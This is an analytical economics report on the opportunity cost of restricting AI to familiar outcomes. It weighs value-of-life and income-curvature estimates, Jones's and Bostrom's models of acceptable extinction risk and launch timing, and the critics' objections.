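Much of the value that could be lost by restricting AI to familiar outcomes comes from very long lives and very high incomes. Economists value these using the value of a statistical life (VSL) and γ, which sets how fast extra income loses value. Researchers have estimated both from small changes in ordinary lives. Using them to value a 1,400-year life assumes that people's choices about wages and seat belts also show how much they would value a life nobody has had.

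### How economists measure the VSL

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from comparing the pay of similar workers whose jobs carry different risks of death. *The Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf, 2022) describes two other methods. One is to study what people do for their own safety, such as fastening a seat belt or changing the battery in a smoke detector, but researchers then have to guess what the time and bother are worth. The other is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk, though people don't always do what they say they would.

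Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary widely. Banzhaf combined several meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies, and arrived at a central US figure of $8.0 million, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. Some of the variation comes from technical choices. One meta-analysis gives $3.7 million or $6.5 million, depending on which government agency's workplace death figures the original studies used. Another excluded studies that found a negative VSL. No true VSL is negative, but excluding results that are too low by chance while keeping those that are too high by chance raises the average.

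The figures also vary between countries. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* gives an average of about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in richer ones. Most of this gap probably reflects what people can afford.

### From a wage to a century

Suppose an economist wants to value 100 extra years of life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, using the fact that workers get $800 more a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Multiplying $800 by 10,000 gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $8 million. This treats one large risk as many small ones, which is reasonable for a group of 10,000 workers but less so for one person, since hardly anyone would accept $8 million in exchange for certain death.

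Dividing by 40 gives $200,000 for each remaining year. The economist assumes the worker saw the danger as a possible loss of 40 equally valuable years. But the worker may have been thinking mainly about their children, or about how frightening the accident would be.

Multiplying by 100 gives $20 million for the extra century. This assumes that a year at age 150 is worth as much as a year at 45. We can't tell from the worker's choice whether that is true, because it concerned only years the worker already expected to have. The total is also more than three times what an average American would spend in a 140-year life at today's $40,000 a year. Nobody on that income could pay it, so it can only be a measure of welfare expressed in dollars.

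If future years are discounted at 3% a year, the same $8 million implies that the extra century is worth about $3.4 million today (own arithmetic). This differs from the undiscounted answer by a factor of six, about the same as the ratio between the ends of Banzhaf's interval, and the gap would remain even if the VSL were measured perfectly.

Much smaller extrapolations cause trouble too. Banzhaf points out that people at risk from air pollution tend to be older and sicker than the workers in wage studies. He also thinks the evidence is too limited to adjust valuations for the type of risk, although one study found that Japanese households would pay more to avoid a risk from nuclear power than an equal risk from fossil fuels.

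### How economists measure γ

Researchers can infer γ from how people handle risk. If each extra dollar is worth much less to someone than the last, a loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps, so they will pay more for insurance and demand higher returns on risky investments. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that compare changes in people's spending with the returns on their investments. Journals tend to publish some results more readily than others, which had pushed the reported values up. The paper's corrected average is 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

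*New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) uses four methods to estimate this elasticity. One is based on insurance, and another assumes that governments design income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare. The results were broadly consistent, at about 1.5, and the margin of error excluded 1.

These studies therefore favour a somewhat higher γ than happiness surveys do, perhaps because the two measure different things. A person could be very cautious about gambling with their salary and still gain a lot of happiness from a raise. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) argues that every method of estimating how income affects wellbeing requires strong assumptions, because nobody has an objective way to compare wellbeing between people.

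### Two curves that fit the same data

More data on ordinary incomes would not settle how utility behaves at extraordinary ones. Suppose one utility function has γ = 1 at every income. Another is identical up to $500,000 a year, around the top of what surveys cover, and has γ = 2 above that. The two curves have the same height and slope at $500,000. The table shows the value of a year of life under each function, on Jones's scale, where a year at today's average US consumption is worth 6 (own arithmetic).

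| Consumption per year | γ = 1 throughout | γ = 2 above $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| $500,000 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| $5 million | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| $500 million | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| $500 billion | 22.3 | 9.5 |

The gap keeps growing without limit as consumption rises.

Valuing extra years of life raises the same problem. Suppose every year up to 100 counts equally, and each later year counts 3% less than the one before. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 132 ordinary years, compared with 1,400 if every year counts equally (own arithmetic). These assumptions differ only after age 100, and almost everyone who has ever lived died before then.

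### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued for years about how to value conditions nobody has lived in. To decide how much to spend on preventing climate change, they usually multiply the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that very unlikely outcomes can dominate this total, a result he called the dismal theorem. Economists often ignore these outcomes because they seem to add little.

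The theorem concerns the value of one more unit of consumption, usually written c^(−γ), which rises without limit as consumption c approaches zero. If the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than the harm rises, each worse disaster adds more to the expected value than the last, and the expected value is infinite. Weitzman argues that fat-tailed probability distributions, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly, are hard to avoid. Disasters are rare, so nobody can collect enough data to know exactly how rare they are, and allowing for that ignorance raises the probability assigned to extreme outcomes.

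He gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he links to the value people put on avoiding the end of civilisation. If that value is 1,000 times a year's consumption per person and γ is 2, people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If the value is 100 times, roughly in line with an ordinary value of a statistical life, they should give up 33% (own arithmetic). How much to give up therefore depends heavily on a number nobody knows how to measure.

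Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs extreme assumptions. Under Weitzman's formula, societies would spend a large fraction of world income to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of impact. Nordhaus also examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that very large ones were too rare to make the total infinite unless γ was about 4 or more.

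This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Nordhaus's estimates depend on which disasters he includes, and under his formula the least favourable estimate lowers the threshold to about 3.3 (own arithmetic), which is within the range economists use. Past wars and depressions are also weak evidence about the chance of something worse.

Pindyck (2010) argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that an extra unit of consumption may be enormously valuable to starving people, but not infinitely valuable. With any upper limit on that value, the total becomes finite. A thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because moderate disasters may matter more than extreme ones.

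Pindyck is right that the infinity comes from the formula, but Weitzman had already warned that removing the infinity leaves a finite number that depends on where the limit is. Pindyck's own example supports Weitzman. With a fat-tailed distribution and γ = 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is about 13 times today's if the limit applies once consumption falls to an eleventh of its present level, about 63 times at a hundredth, and about 300 times at a thousandth (own arithmetic).

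Very large gains can dominate a calculation in the same way. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of living past 1,000, and the chance falls tenfold each time the age rises tenfold. The years between 1,000 and 10,000 add about 230 years to their life expectancy, and so does each later tenfold increase in age (own arithmetic). If every year counts equally, the value of this prospect depends entirely on where one stops counting. At a 3% discount rate, everything after the first 1,000 years is worth practically nothing.

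### How long people say they want to live

Asking people directly could avoid some of this extrapolation. For *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the Pew Research Center (2013) surveyed 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 38% said they would want the treatments for themselves and 56% said they would not, but 68% thought most other people would want them. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about 11 years more than US life expectancy at the time.

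Taken literally, these answers mean that most of the value of a 1,400-year life is imaginary. But they depend on what people think old age would be like, and Pew's question did not guarantee good health. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) asked 1,000 Americans how long they would want to live if they were guaranteed mental and physical health. About four in five chose 120 years or more.

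The promise of health probably explains much of the gap between the two samples, since a person who pictures 30 years in a nursing home has good reason to refuse a longer life. It may not explain the whole gap, because the samples differ in other ways. Most of Pew's respondents had also never heard of radical life extension before the interview, so many were giving a first reaction.

Neither survey shows what people would do if the choice were real. A healthy 89-year-old who once gave 90 as the ideal lifespan might well want another year, and another after that. Someone who rejects a lifespan of 120 when they are 40 can still accept, one at a time, every treatment that leads to it.

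### Predicting how a new life would feel

People are often wrong about how a change in their lives will make them feel. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 kidney patients with 49 healthy people. The patients spent many hours a week attached to a dialysis machine. Both groups recorded their moods several times a day for a week, and the patients were about as happy as the healthy people. The healthy people had expected life on dialysis to be much worse.

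People can also misjudge how a career outcome will affect their happiness. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the years after being given or refused a permanent post. The junior academics expected a large difference, but among academics who had already been through the decision, those refused a post were about as happy as those given one.

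Adaptation has limits, however. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Lucas followed people in Germany and Britain for years and found that those who became disabled remained less satisfied with life than before. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found that large lottery wins in Sweden raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of the effect fading, but had much less effect on day-to-day happiness.

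This evidence is a reason to distrust both enthusiasm and disgust about radical futures. People who expect a 1,400-year life to be blissful may be forgetting that they would get used to it, and people who expect it to be unbearably dull may be making the same mistake as the healthy people who imagined dialysis. Adaptation may leave a wealthier person no happier than before, but it matters less to the value of a longer life, because a person who gets used to being 300 still has the extra years.

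### Should unreliable estimates count for less?

Statistically, a surprising estimate deserves less trust when it is unreliable. Suppose experience with past improvements suggests that a radical gain would be about as valuable as all the familiar gains together, give or take a factor of 10. A calculation then puts it at 1,000 times as valuable as those gains, but could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The standard way to combine the two estimates gives more weight to the more precise one, so the best guess falls from 1,000 times to about 4 times.

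But the same example shows how uncertainty can raise the expected value. A gain ten times larger than the best guess would be worth 40 times the familiar gains, while one ten times smaller would still be worth 0.4 times. Because the gain can exceed the best guess by much more than it can fall short, the average over all the possibilities is about 33 times the familiar gains (own arithmetic, assuming the best guess is as likely to be too low by any given factor as too high by the same factor).

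Lowering the estimate is right only if past improvements are a fair guide to radical ones. They probably are for another decade of healthy life, which resembles what medicine has already achieved, but they are a much poorer guide to a civilisation of digital minds, because nobody has a record of similar changes.

Giving weight to the upside requires that value isn't capped at a low level and that the downside is limited. The example simply assumes a limited downside, since the gain can be small but never negative. But some radical futures could be terrible.

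A longer life meets the second condition better than most radical gains do. Someone who grew bored after 300 years could stop the treatment, so they would risk much less than they might gain. But being able to stop protects them only from their own mistake. If longer lives let a dictator rule for 500 years, his subjects couldn't escape by giving up their own treatments. A society that had handed power to digital minds might be unable to take it back. So the case for counting on the upside is much stronger for changes that people can try and then reverse.

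## How large would the opportunity cost be, and which assumptions move it most?

Keeping AI within familiar conditions gives up the radical gains, at least for a time, but could lower the chance of catastrophe. Whether that is a good trade depends on how large the radical gains are compared with everything the restriction keeps.

### A break-even rule

Let B be the value of the world without AI's gains, F the familiar gains and R the radical gains, and count a catastrophe such as human extinction as zero. An unrestricted AI that goes well with probability p has an expected value of p × (B + F + R). An outcome-conservative AI that goes well with probability q has an expected value of q × (B + F). The restriction is therefore better when

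q/p > 1 + R/(B + F)

Suppose the restriction raises the chance of success from 80% to 95%, a ratio of 1.19. It is then worthwhile if the radical gains (R) are worth less than about 19% of B + F. If unrestricted AI already has an 80% chance of going well, even a restriction that guarantees success (q = 100%) isn't worthwhile once R exceeds 25% of B + F. If the chance is only 50%, that limit rises to 100% of B + F (own arithmetic).

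The rule leaves out two complications, which have opposite effects on the limit for R. Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. If a quarter of the unrestricted failures were as bad as B + F is good, the restriction in the example would be worthwhile with R up to 25% instead of 19%. A restriction may also fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it only moves development to less careful places, where AI has a 70% chance of going well and bringing the radical gains. The limit would fall from 19% to about 13% (own arithmetic).

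### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction, and asks how long people should run it. He concludes that they should stop once a year of life is worth more than g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. With a 1% risk, the threshold is 10 years. A year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption in the United States today, and that number rises as people get richer.

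In Jones's model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. People should stop using it when a year of life becomes worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. That ratio starts at 6, and with a 1% risk the stopping point is 10. The time it takes to get there depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ = 1, it takes 40 years, and people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ = 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping point is only 5, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody knows how to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one.

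In a second model he avoids guessing the risk. He calculates the highest one-off chance of extinction that people should accept for a given benefit, which is the risk cutoff. With today's consumption set at 1, welfare per person now alive is

U = ū/(d + m) − 1/[(γ − 1)(d + m + (γ − 1)g)]

Here m is the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate, ū is the ceiling on the value of a year of life, and d is the discount rate minus the birth rate. The first term is what life would be worth if everyone had unlimited income from the start. The second term subtracts the shortfall, which shrinks as growth gets faster.

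Jones assumes that without AI, d is 1%, growth is 2% and the death rate is 1%, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. When γ = 2, ū is 7, so welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 350 − 25 = 325. Infinite income would raise welfare only to 350, so people should accept a risk of at most 25/350, or 7.1%, to get it. Halving the death rate would raise the first term from 350 to 467, a far larger gain.

| Risk cutoff | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
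|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because, as Jones puts it, they are in the same units as the risk. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the ceiling on the value of income doesn't limit this benefit.

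Jones argues that population growth doesn't drive this result, even though a lower death rate with unchanged births means more people. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles total welfare, so people who judge outcomes by total welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to get it.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones reduces d from 1% to −0.45%, with γ = 2 and infinite income. If the death rate, m, stays the same, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% warrants caution because d + m is then only 0.05%, and dividing by a number so close to zero makes the future with AI look about 11 times as valuable as the one without (own arithmetic).

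### A familiar path and a radical one

Jones compares AI with no AI, but his equation can also compare restricted AI with unrestricted AI. If the restricted path brings 4% growth and a life expectancy of 110, ten years more than his baseline, its value with γ = 2 rises from 325 to 350. Infinite income with no extra years of life would be worth almost exactly the same (own arithmetic).

The next table shows how much better several unrestricted paths would be than this restricted one if all of them went well (own arithmetic).

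| Unrestricted path | γ = 2 | γ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, life expectancy 110 | 2% better | 36% better |
| Infinite income, life expectancy 110 | 5% better | 13 times as good |
| 10% growth, life expectancy 200 | 31% better | 94% better |
| Infinite income, life expectancy 200 | 33% better | 17 times as good |

These percentages are R/(B + F), so they can be used directly in the break-even rule. With γ = 2, a restriction that raises the chance of success from 80% to 95% is clearly worthwhile if it gives up only infinite income, since 5% is well below the 19% break-even limit. If it also gives up lifespans of 200 years, even a perfectly safe restriction would not be worthwhile, because 33% is above the 25% limit.

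The "13 times" is much less solid than the 5% because it depends on how close the chosen γ is to 1. With γ = 1.001, infinite income would make the unrestricted path about 124 times as good, and with γ = 1 it would make it infinitely good (own arithmetic). Happiness surveys support a γ of about 1 at the incomes people have, but they can't show that it holds at infinite incomes. At 10% growth, which is still extraordinary, near-logarithmic utility gives a much smaller figure of 36%.

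Restricted AI also has to be better than no AI. When γ = 2, its familiar gains raise welfare from 325 to 350, so it is worth building only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 7% (own arithmetic). If the restriction left a 10% risk, restricted AI would not be worth building, even if unrestricted AI were far more dangerous.

### Gains lost and gains delayed

The opportunity cost is smaller if the restriction is temporary. If people follow the restricted path for 20 years and then allow 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years, going straight to the unrestricted path is only 9% better with γ = 2, compared with 31% if the restriction never ends (own arithmetic). Raising the chance of success from 80% to 95% would therefore justify the 20-year restriction but not a permanent one. Jones leaves delay out of his model but notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still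 fall.

Delaying AI would still lead to deaths it could have prevented. If AI could immediately prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.78% of the people now alive. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million people on average. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

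A much smaller cut in extinction risk would justify a delay that postponed only familiar gains. Judging by the Japanese figures for men, cures for cancer, heart disease and stroke would save up to 45% of those who die and give each about 13 more years. Delaying these cures by a year would lose roughly 360 million years of life. Extinction would take about 57 years from each of 8 billion people, counting the 17 extra years from catching up and cures. A year's delay would therefore save as many years of life as it lost if it cut the risk by only 0.08 percentage points (own arithmetic).

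Anyone who expects AI to transform medicine has to take the deaths from delaying it seriously. If scientists would otherwise cure cancer around 2200, and AI could do it within years of matching human researchers, slowing AI down means that people die who could have lived. But someone can accept this, and even think faster AI is the best hope for their own grandparents, and still want to slow down, because extinction would also kill everyone who could have waited for a later cure.

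Poor people can't afford existing cures for many deadly diseases, and new drugs need trials, so AI would not save 62 million people in its first year just by inventing treatments. A short delay would therefore lead to fewer deaths than that figure suggests.

### Bostrom's thresholds

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live, and a successful launch would give them 1,400. Launching would then increase their expected years of life as long as the risk of death was below 97%. If success gave them only 60 years, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Most of the acceptable risk therefore depends on the years of life that only a radical change could provide.

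A better quality of life after the launch raises the lower threshold much more than the higher one. If life were twice as good, the lower threshold would rise from 33% to 67% and the higher one from 97% to 99%. A 3% discount rate cuts the original 33% to 15% and the original 97% to 44% (own arithmetic, assuming a constant yearly risk of death).

The thresholds also vary between people. With a 3% discount rate, someone with nine years left should accept a risk of up to 78% for a chance of 1,400 years, while someone with 60 years left should accept at most 34% (own arithmetic). Bostrom points out that old, sick, poor or miserable people generally have reason to want an earlier launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethicists recommend, the best launch date for everyone moves earlier.

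Bostrom considers one view that would push it later, which he calls the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond 70 adds little. Anyone who holds this view would lose little by giving up a very long life. Bostrom argues that the view is plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that people value life beyond 70, even in poor health, but it is little evidence of whether they would value a tenth century.

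### When to launch

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer. His model has a yearly death rate before the launch, m₀, of 1/40 and a rate afterwards, m₁, of 1/1,400. The chance that a launch kills everyone falls by a fixed percentage each year, at a continuous rate r. Waiting lowers that chance, but some people die before the launch. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

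p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold p* is 19%. Launching immediately is best if the risk is already below 19%, and otherwise it is best to wait until the risk falls below that level. The table shows the best delay for several cases, calculated for this report from Bostrom's formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
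|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is fast, a short delay is enough. If it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. For a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, adding a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9 years to 15. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay drops to about 6 years (own arithmetic).

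In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower after that. The best policy is often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. If people can also choose how fast to get there, hurrying through the earlier stage is better in many cases.

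He also adds safety tests. At the start, nobody knows whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This helps only if whoever decides is willing to act on a failed test.

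The short delays in the table depend heavily on the assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40 a year. That rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies that about 200 million people will die in the coming year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive are fairly young and can wait a decade at little risk. Among people now alive, the actual death rate would rise from 0.78% a year to about 0.9% over the next decade. With those rates, the best delay for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year is about ten years, not eight months (own arithmetic). Bostrom's case for hurrying is therefore weaker than his figures suggest, even if one accepts his ethics.

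Bostrom warns that a pause might push development into secret or military projects, or let better chips accumulate so that progress is explosive when it resumes. A pause could also become permanent. In the break-even rule, the first two dangers lower the chance that a restriction succeeds, while a permanent ban means the gain is lost rather than delayed.

### What the critics say

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper's message abhorrent. He objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish concern for the far future. He also objects that it measures how long and how well people would live but largely ignores what they want. Häggström expects that an average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Nobody has asked people whether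 they would accept such a risk, and he thinks that building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Others reject the idea that a 97% chance of killing everyone could be worth taking. In the simple model, that gamble is exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the certain killing, yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild. Jones admits that his own model has the same feature and says that treating extinction as worse would lower his cutoffs.

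Bostrom replied to critics that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it deserves consideration alongside others, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future.

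That last reply misses the main point. People can care less about future generations than about themselves and still mind a great deal if there are none. Even a little of this concern would justify a much later launch. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula recommends launching after 9 years, when the chance of extinction is still 32% and life expectancy is 774 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16% (own arithmetic).

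Häggström expects Bostrom, when challenged, to retreat from a bold recommendation to the claim that he was only exploring one view. This criticism is partly fair. The paper does state its limits, since its title mentions "existing people" and Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. But the abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and a policymaker could easily remember that line and forget the assumptions.

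The objection about preferences most affects the size of the opportunity cost. If the Americans who told Pew that they would not want to live to 120 mean it, the longest lives are worth little to them, and they would be running the risk for other people's benefit. If they have misjudged what a long, healthy life would be like, the opportunity cost to them is real even though they don't see it. Bostrom's method assumes that they have misjudged, while Häggström's consent rule goes by what they say they want.

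The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against giving extinction special treatment. It disputes the idea that AI calls for a different framework from the one people use for housing, medicine or war, and traces that idea to Bostrom's 2003 argument about astronomical numbers of future lives. But accepting Bostrom's argument would not rule out waiting. On the total view, a short delay loses almost nothing, so a temporary restriction that made success even slightly more likely would be worth it, though a permanent one would be a disaster.

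### Changing one assumption at a time

The last table starts from one case and changes one assumption in each row (own arithmetic, using Jones's equation except where the row names a moral view). In the starting case, restricted AI brings 4% growth and a life expectancy of 110, and has a 95% chance of going well. Unrestricted AI brings 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200. The restriction is permanent, γ is 2 and the discount rate is 1%. The birth rate is zero, so only people alive now count. The right-hand column gives the risk of catastrophe from unrestricted AI above which the restriction is better.

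| Assumption | Extra value of the unrestricted path | Restrict if its risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 31% | 27% |
| γ = 1.01 | 94% | 51% |
| γ = 3 | 28% | 26% |
| No discounting | 85% | 49% |
| 3% discount rate | 16% | 18% |
| Unrestricted AI adds no further years of life | 2% | 7% |
| Unrestricted AI brings lives of 1,400 years | 84% | 48% |
| Restricted AI has an 85% chance of going well | 31% | 35% |
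| Restricted AI has a 99% chance of going well | 31% | 24% |
| Restriction ends after 20 years | 9% | 13% |
| Total view, permanent restriction | about a trillionfold | practically 100% |
| Total view, restriction ends after 20 years | almost none | 5% |
| Radical gains count for nothing | none | 5% |

The choice of moral view changes the answer most, from 5% to practically 100%. On the total view, nearly all of that range depends on whether the restriction ends. Among the other assumptions, longevity has the largest effect. The curvature γ matters less here than in Jones's most extreme cases because income grows by 10% a year instead of becoming infinite. With infinite income and a γ of 1.01, the 51% would be 94%.

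The effect of longer lives also depends on the discount rate. With lives of 1,400 years and no discounting, people should restrict AI only if its risk is above 93%. At a 3% discount rate, that threshold falls to 28%, almost the same as in the starting case.
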